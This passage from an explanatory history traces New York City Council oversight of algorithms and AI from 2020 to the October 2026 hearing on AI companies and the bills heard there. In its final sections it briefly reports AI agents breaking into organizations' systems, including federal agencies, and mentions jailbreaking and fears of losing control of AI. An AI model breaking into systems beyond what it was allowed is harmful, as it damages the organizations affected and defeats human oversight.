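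On January 22, 2020, Holden held a hearing on the aftermath of Local Law 49 and on two bills, Koo's and Int. 1447. Int. 1447 would have required a yearly inventory of the data that mayoral agencies collected, including who could use each data set and whether it was on the open data portal. The administration had already chosen another approach in Executive Order 50. As City & State (2019) explained, the mayor's order had the new officer draw up principles for agencies, while Koo's bill specified what they would have to disclose.

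The civil liberties groups all backed Int. 1806, but they had different concerns:

- **NYCLU.** Schwarz gave Int. 1806 "qualified support" and worried that its definition would cover virus scanners and automatic software updates, which would bury the important systems in trivial entries. He supported the aim of Int. 1447 but thought its exceptions for privacy, public safety, cybersecurity and trade secrets would leave it adding little to the Open Data Law.
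- **Brennan Center for Justice.** Hecht-Felella (2020), in *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice*, supported both bills and urged the Council not to exempt the police. The center had fought the department in court for years over its crime-prediction software, and the records it won were heavily redacted. They did not reveal which data went into the program, and the system did not store its inputs or outputs, so outsiders could hardly test it for bias.
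- **Surveillance Technology Oversight Project.** Cahn (2020), in *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, called Int. 1806 a "modest first step". He argued that secrecy also hurts agencies, and cited a Michigan system that wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and might cost the state millions in compensation. Cahn and the Brennan Center both wanted the Council to pass the POST Act as well, a separate bill on police surveillance tools.

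Int. 1447 apparently never passed, in which case it lapsed when the session ended in December 2021. The Council passed an amended Int. 1806 on December 15, 2021, almost two years after the hearing. A mayor has 30 days to act on a bill, and that period extended past the end of de Blasio's term. The bill was returned unsigned on January 14, 2022, two weeks after Eric Adams took office, and became Local Law 35 of 2022.

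The final text, in the New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2022), replaced "automated decision system" with "algorithmic tool". The term covers tools that are derived from machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or similar methods and that agencies use in decisions that "materially impact" people's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. It excludes basic processes such as calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, as well as tools for purely internal matters. This definition addresses Schwarz's complaint about trivial entries, but it could also leave out a simple script or spreadsheet with serious effects, the danger that the *Fast Company* piece had described.

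By December 31 each year, every agency must report the tools it used during the previous calendar year. For each one it must give:

- the tool's name and a brief description;
- the agency's purpose in using it;
- the type and source of the data;
- how the agency uses the results;
- any vendor's role, and the vendor's name "when feasible";
- the month and year when the agency began to use it, if known.

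The Mayor's Office of Operations, or another office the mayor chooses, compiles the answers and sends them to the mayor and the Speaker by March 31. Agencies may withhold information if disclosing it would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation. The law covers the police department, which can use the same exceptions. Unlike Local Law 49, it has no separate exception for proprietary information, although trade secrets matter less when agencies only have to describe their tools.

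Koo's law gave the Council roughly the list the administration had refused in autumn 2017. It did not bring back Vacca's demands for source code and public testing, and it did not require agencies to check their tools for bias or explain decisions to the people affected.

### A law for private employers

The task force had treated private companies' algorithms as outside its remit, although the public raised them. Tenants of the Atlantic Plaza Towers apartments said at its second forum that their landlord planned to install facial recognition at the entrance. The Council moved into this area with Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The bill appears to have gone through the Committee on Technology while Holden was chair.

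An employer that uses such a tool needs a bias audit, in which an independent auditor tests the tool for disparate impact. A tool has a disparate impact if it applies the same process to everyone but produces worse results for one group. To check a program that screens résumés, for example, an auditor can compare the share of women it passes with the share of men. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, employers must also tell applicants that they use automated technology and give them a link to an audit. The Council required private employers to test for bias but had not required city agencies to do so.

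Stoyanovich thought the audit requirement would be "easy to meet" because vendors would have wide latitude to interpret it, according to Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the bill gave too little detail on how to carry out an audit. Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic audits, argued that vendors should not be solely responsible for audits and called for outside oversight of them.

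## From agency algorithms to AI companies, 2022–2026

Jennifer Gutiérrez became chair in January 2022, the same month that Koo's reporting bill became Local Law 35 and Mayor Eric Adams created OTI. The Adams administration also cut the algorithms officer post that de Blasio had created in 2019, and OTI absorbed its duties, according to City & State New York's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). OTI then both helped agencies adopt new technology and collected their reports on the algorithms they used. Gutiérrez told StateScoop that the administration was piloting AI services without disclosing much about the contracts or whether anyone had checked the tools for bias. She concluded that oversight of AI "had to be separate" from OTI.

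One of those services was a chatbot for small-business owners on MyCity, the administration's online portal for city services. The committee held a hearing on MyCity on September 30, 2024. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which had published the 2019 shadow report, warned that private firms can avoid responsibility when a public AI project fails. Her example was the chatbot, which had given people incorrect information, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Kate Brennan, Associate Director of AI Now Institute* (2024). She objected to the city favoring outside contracts over in-house technology jobs.

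### What agencies reported

Local Law 35 gave the committee yearly figures to work with. New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives the totals for the first four years:

| Year of use | Agencies that reported tools | Tools reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

The rise may reflect better reporting as well as wider use. OTI worked with 45 agencies on the 2023 figures and then invited 24 more offices, including the Council, to take part. For 2025, 58 agencies took part, and 39 reported no tools, including Buildings, Finance and Sanitation. The health department reported the most, with 17, and the Police Department reported three.

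An entry for the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the city's child welfare agency, illustrates how much the public learns. Since 2018 ACS has used a machine-learning model to rank open child abuse investigations. The model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, and each case gets the score of its highest-risk child. ACS opens about 50,000 investigations a year and has staff to give about 3,000 of them an extra quality review, so it picks the cases with the highest scores. The reviewers and investigators do not see the scores. ACS trained the model on about 815,000 records of past cases and tested it on another 205,000.

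That is far more than the task force could get from the city in 2019, but the entry has no accuracy figures and no results by race or neighborhood. City & State reported that critics had faulted an ACS risk tool, apparently this one, for using variables that correlate with poverty, such as neighborhood and family size. The ACS entry describes the input only as administrative data about a family's past and current involvement with child welfare. Readers cannot tell from this whether the critics are right, and Local Law 35 does not require ACS to publish information that would settle the question.

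The reports also had gaps. The state comptroller had audited the city's use of AI and found that important agencies had incomplete approaches to governing it. In October 2024, Council member Julie Menin cited the audit and a Department of Education tool missing from the agency's reports, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926* (2024). Gutiérrez asked OTI about other differences between the audit and the agencies' reports, answers that read only "NA", and publicly known police facial recognition tools that did not match the department's entries. OTI had one employee dedicated to the reports, an "algorithms reporting manager", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI staffing for Local Law 35 and AI initiatives* (2024).

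### The hearing of October 28, 2024

Those questions came at a hearing on agencies' use of automated decision systems and AI, where the committee also considered four bills. Int. 199, from Gutiérrez, would have created an Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity. Menin's Int. 926 would have required OTI to write rules for the responsible use of AI. Int. 1024, also from Gutiérrez, would have required a central list of approved AI tools. Int. 1099 would have required reports on how algorithmic tools affected city employees and their duties.

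Alex Foard, OTI's executive director of research and collaboration, argued that the city already had a plan. OTI had published an AI Action Plan with 37 actions in October 2023. It is unclear how many of these OTI had completed. The New York City Council (2024) reported that Foard said OTI had completed 31, but a chapter-by-chapter summary of the Council hearing describes OTI as "initiating or completing" 31. A year later, OTI told City & State that it had "addressed" 35.

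Gutiérrez spent much of her time asking whether agencies had to follow OTI's principles for AI. Foard said they were not mandatory. When she asked what would happen to an agency that ignored them, he could not name a specific way to enforce them. OTI was still designing a process for assessing risks and monitoring tools, and Foard said it was too early to know whether OTI would be able to recommend that an agency stop using a tool. She also asked how New Yorkers would find out that an algorithm had played a part in a decision about them. Foard replied that the yearly reports covered the city as a whole, while notice to individuals depended on each agency's policies.

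OTI objected to Int. 199, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). It said a new office might "unintentionally dismantle" OTI's work on risk assessment and its arrangements for Local Law 35, and would take over some of the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights, which investigates discrimination. Gutiérrez pressed Foard to say exactly what the bill would dismantle, and pointed out that the mayor had supported a similar bill at the state level.

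On Int. 926, Foard testified that AI was changing too fast for formal rules. Rules could soon be out of date, and amending them would slow OTI down, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 926* (2024). Menin called this position "shocking" in citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin questions OTI on AI governance and responsible use* (2024). OTI's argument works against rules that name a particular test or product, since these may well date quickly. It does not work against a rule that someone must check a tool for bias before an agency uses it on the public, because that rule still makes sense when a better model comes out.

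The advocates mostly wanted stronger bills. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Darío Maestro* (2024), Maestro, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), asked the Council to specify the standards and audits in Int. 926 and to pause the use of AI in sensitive areas. He also wanted the new office to have real enforcement power. In citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on the role of the Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity* (2024), Gutiérrez asked him about OTI's plan, and he replied that Int. 926 relied too heavily on OTI, given its "somewhat erratic record" in carrying out local laws on AI. He accepted that a new office might overlap with existing ones and that the city would have to sort this out. Bryan Lozano of the Tech:NYC Foundation, which is linked to the city's technology industry, asked for balanced regulation.

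The committee laid over all four bills, which means that it put off a vote.

### Three laws and an office

The vote came 13 months later, on November 25, 2025. The committee met at 11:30 that morning, amended Ints. 199, 926 and 1024 and approved them, and the full Council passed them the same day. Int. 199 got four votes to none in committee, with Erik Bottcher absent, and 48 to none in the full Council, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). Gutiérrez called the package the GUARD Act, for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. All three bills became law, as intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* shows:

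| Bill | In October 2024 | As passed | Local law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Int. 199 | Creates an Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity | Creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability | 188 of 2025 |
| Int. 926 | OTI writes rules for responsible use | The new office sets basic standards for AI that affects the public | 193 of 2025 |
| Int. 1024 | A central list of approved AI tools | A public list of the AI systems the new office has assessed before use | 195 of 2025 |

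The main change was to Int. 926, whose final text moved the job of setting standards from OTI to the new office. This addressed Maestro's complaint that the bill depended on OTI. It did less about his other complaint, since the office still has to work out the standards. The New York City Council (2025) said the standards would apply when agencies develop, buy, deploy or use AI.

Under Int. 199, the office assesses a tool's risks before an agency starts using it, takes comments and complaints from the public, and reports its findings to the mayor and the Council. It can also take "corrective action" on a tool already in use. This comes closer to Vacca's 2017 aims than Local Law 35 did, because an official now has to examine the tools as well as list them. Nobody outside the city government can see source code or run their own tests.

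Gutiérrez dismissed the Action Plan as "words on a page". OTI's spokesman, Ray Legendre, replied that its expert panel, preliminary guidance and listening sessions were "real-world, substantive actions". John Paul Farmer, a chief technology officer under de Blasio, questioned in City & State whether City Hall would give the office any power, and whether its reviews would be quick enough for agencies and flexible enough to let them test low-risk tools. Gutiérrez said that oversight without staff "becomes a slogan", and her office drafted a memo to keep the work from stalling under the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani.

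At the same meeting the committee approved Int. 1235, a bill from Gale Brewer, the committee's first chair, that requires every agency to use one online portal for freedom of information requests. Citizens Union (2026) dates that law to December 26, 2025, a month after the Council's vote. The three AI laws have neighboring numbers, so they probably became law the same way, without Adams signing or vetoing them.

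It is less clear whether the Office of Algorithmic Accountability is operating. In New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025), Gutiérrez and the Council expected Local Law 35 to "fit into this office". OTI still published the Local Law 35 reports in March 2026 and asked readers to send it their questions. This is weak evidence that the new office was inactive, since the reports covered 2025 and OTI had begun the work before the law creating the office passed. But for the Council's big AI hearing in October 2026, the Speaker's office announced city officials from OTI, its cybersecurity command, the consumer department and emergency management, and none from the new office, which would be odd if it had a director and staff by then.

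In June 2025, during Gutiérrez's last year, the committee also held a hearing on automation and jobs. Int. 1099 was not on the agenda in November. On December 8 the committee held a hearing on digital privacy, which included a bill to create a task force on AI's different effects on men and women. On December 18 the Council passed Int. 1066, which requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Adams left office without acting on it, and the bill came back unsigned on January 20, 2026, according to the clerk's certificate in New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026).

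### A new chair and a hearing of the whole Council

Carmen De La Rosa became chair of the committee in January 2026, and Menin, the sponsor of Int. 926, became Speaker. The Council's largest AI project that year came from Menin and concerned the companies that make AI. On September 25 she announced a package of bills and a hearing of the Committee of the Whole, which lets the Speaker bring all 51 members together. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Council had not held such a hearing since 2022.

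Menin invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. None came, but the first four companies sent other staff. SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena, and Menin's spokesperson did not expect it to send anyone (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026). The city told CBS News that no government anywhere had held such a hearing before (*New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, 2026). Congress had held hearings on AI for years, so the claim makes sense only in a narrower form, such as that no city legislature had questioned the leading companies about the dangers.

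The October 5 hearing lasted just over ten hours. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) counts 106 speakers. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke first. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, said the companies worked in the "Move fast, break things" style of a start-up. He thought people would probably lose control of AI, and that human extinction could follow. Besides such forecasts, members had in mind recent incidents in which AI agents broke into several organizations' systems, including those of federal agencies.

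A photograph accompanying McDonough's *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (2026) shows De La Rosa sitting with Menin and questioning the company representatives. Menin asked each representative to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

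Dwyer had a point, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a figure. She also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them. But a company that adopts this standard has to persuade someone that its case is strong enough, and the Council's lead bill would have someone outside the company make that judgment.

### The ten bills

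The Council heard Ints. 2599 to 2606 together with two bills with much lower numbers, 161 and 504, which members must have introduced earlier in the session. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, submitted comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, which help to match the numbers with the subjects:

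| Bills | Subject |
|---|---|
| Int. 2602 | Outside validation of an AI system before a business may market, sell or deploy it in the city |
| Ints. 2600 and 2605 | A right for New Yorkers to sue, and rewards for whistleblowers |
| Int. 2601 | Reports on AI incidents |
| Ints. 2599 and 2603 | Rules on chatbots and disclosure |
| Int. 504 | Deceptive deepfakes |
| Ints. 2604, 2606 and 161 | Probably emergency planning, protection for workers who report dangers, and agency reports on AI's effects on their staff |

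The central idea of Int. 2602, the lead bill, resembles that of Gutiérrez's Int. 199, under which someone other than a tool's user assesses it before it goes into use. Int. 199 applies this to city agencies, which the Council already oversees. Int. 2602 would extend it to any business that offers AI in New York, and would also require a human-operated "kill switch" to shut the system down.

People could sue an AI company if its weak safeguards let someone trick a system into ignoring its restrictions, known as "jailbreaking", and harm followed. Whistleblowers would receive a share of the fines the city recovered from AI companies. City contractors would have 24 hours to report an AI safety incident. The city can set such a condition for companies that want its business, as Ellen Goodman argued about algorithms in 2017.

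The two bills on agencies' staff and emergency planning fall within the committee's traditional oversight of city government. Most of the others regulate private businesses, so the consumer protection committee could also claim jurisdiction over them.

### The case for and against

Menin, who had once run the consumer department, justified the bills by pointing to the lack of federal rules. She told Gioino that the city regulated "everything from barber shops to nail salons" while AI had very little regulation. She disagreed that the bills would drive companies away, arguing that people are more willing to use a product they trust. She defended the rewards and protections for whistleblowers by arguing that the public had first learned of AI's dangers from whistleblowers.

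Tomkowitz accepted that governments should regulate AI but thought the Council had drafted its bills too broadly. Terms such as "AI model", "AI provider" and "chatbot" could cover ordinary customer-service and office software as well as the most powerful systems. A small shop with an automated help window might face duties meant for OpenAI. Tomkowitz wanted the Council to confine Int. 2602 to clearly defined high-risk uses, and to ask companies for risk assessments and documentation instead of requiring them to get approval.

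The Chamber's second complaint was that several bills would make companies meet standards that did not yet exist. This is a serious problem for Int. 2602 in particular, because a company cannot estimate the cost of validation, or know whether it would pass, until someone decides what the validator has to test. STOP had raised a related concern about Int. 926, that vague standards can let everyone pass. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, had already drawn that criticism over its bias audits.

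Tomkowitz also asked whether the city needed its own rules now that the state had enacted the RAISE Act, its law on the safety of advanced AI models. Companies might have to satisfy conflicting city, state and federal rules. The overlap is likely to be greatest for safety checks and incident reports from the large developers. A state law on advanced models seems less likely to duplicate a bill on agencies' staff or the city's emergency plans. The Chamber supported emergency planning and protection for workers who report dangers in good faith. It opposed the right to sue and the whistleblower rewards, which it expected to encourage speculative lawsuits, and asked that companies have enough time to verify the facts before having to report an incident.

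The federal government could also be an obstacle. President Trump had set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and Colorado weakened its law five weeks after the task force sued, Gioino reported. A city that regulated AI more strictly than its state would be an obvious candidate for a similar suit.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, urged the Council to address the harms that AI was already causing New Yorkers. EPIC (2026) noted that none of the four companies' representatives, who testified under oath, could confirm that their company had liability insurance for a catastrophe. Menin and other members held that companies should answer for the harm they cause and that self-regulation was not enough. The companies' representatives said they were open to some of the Council's proposals, according to ABC News.

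All ten bills were still proposals on October 26, when the Chamber published its comments. The Council has until the end of 2029 to pass them.
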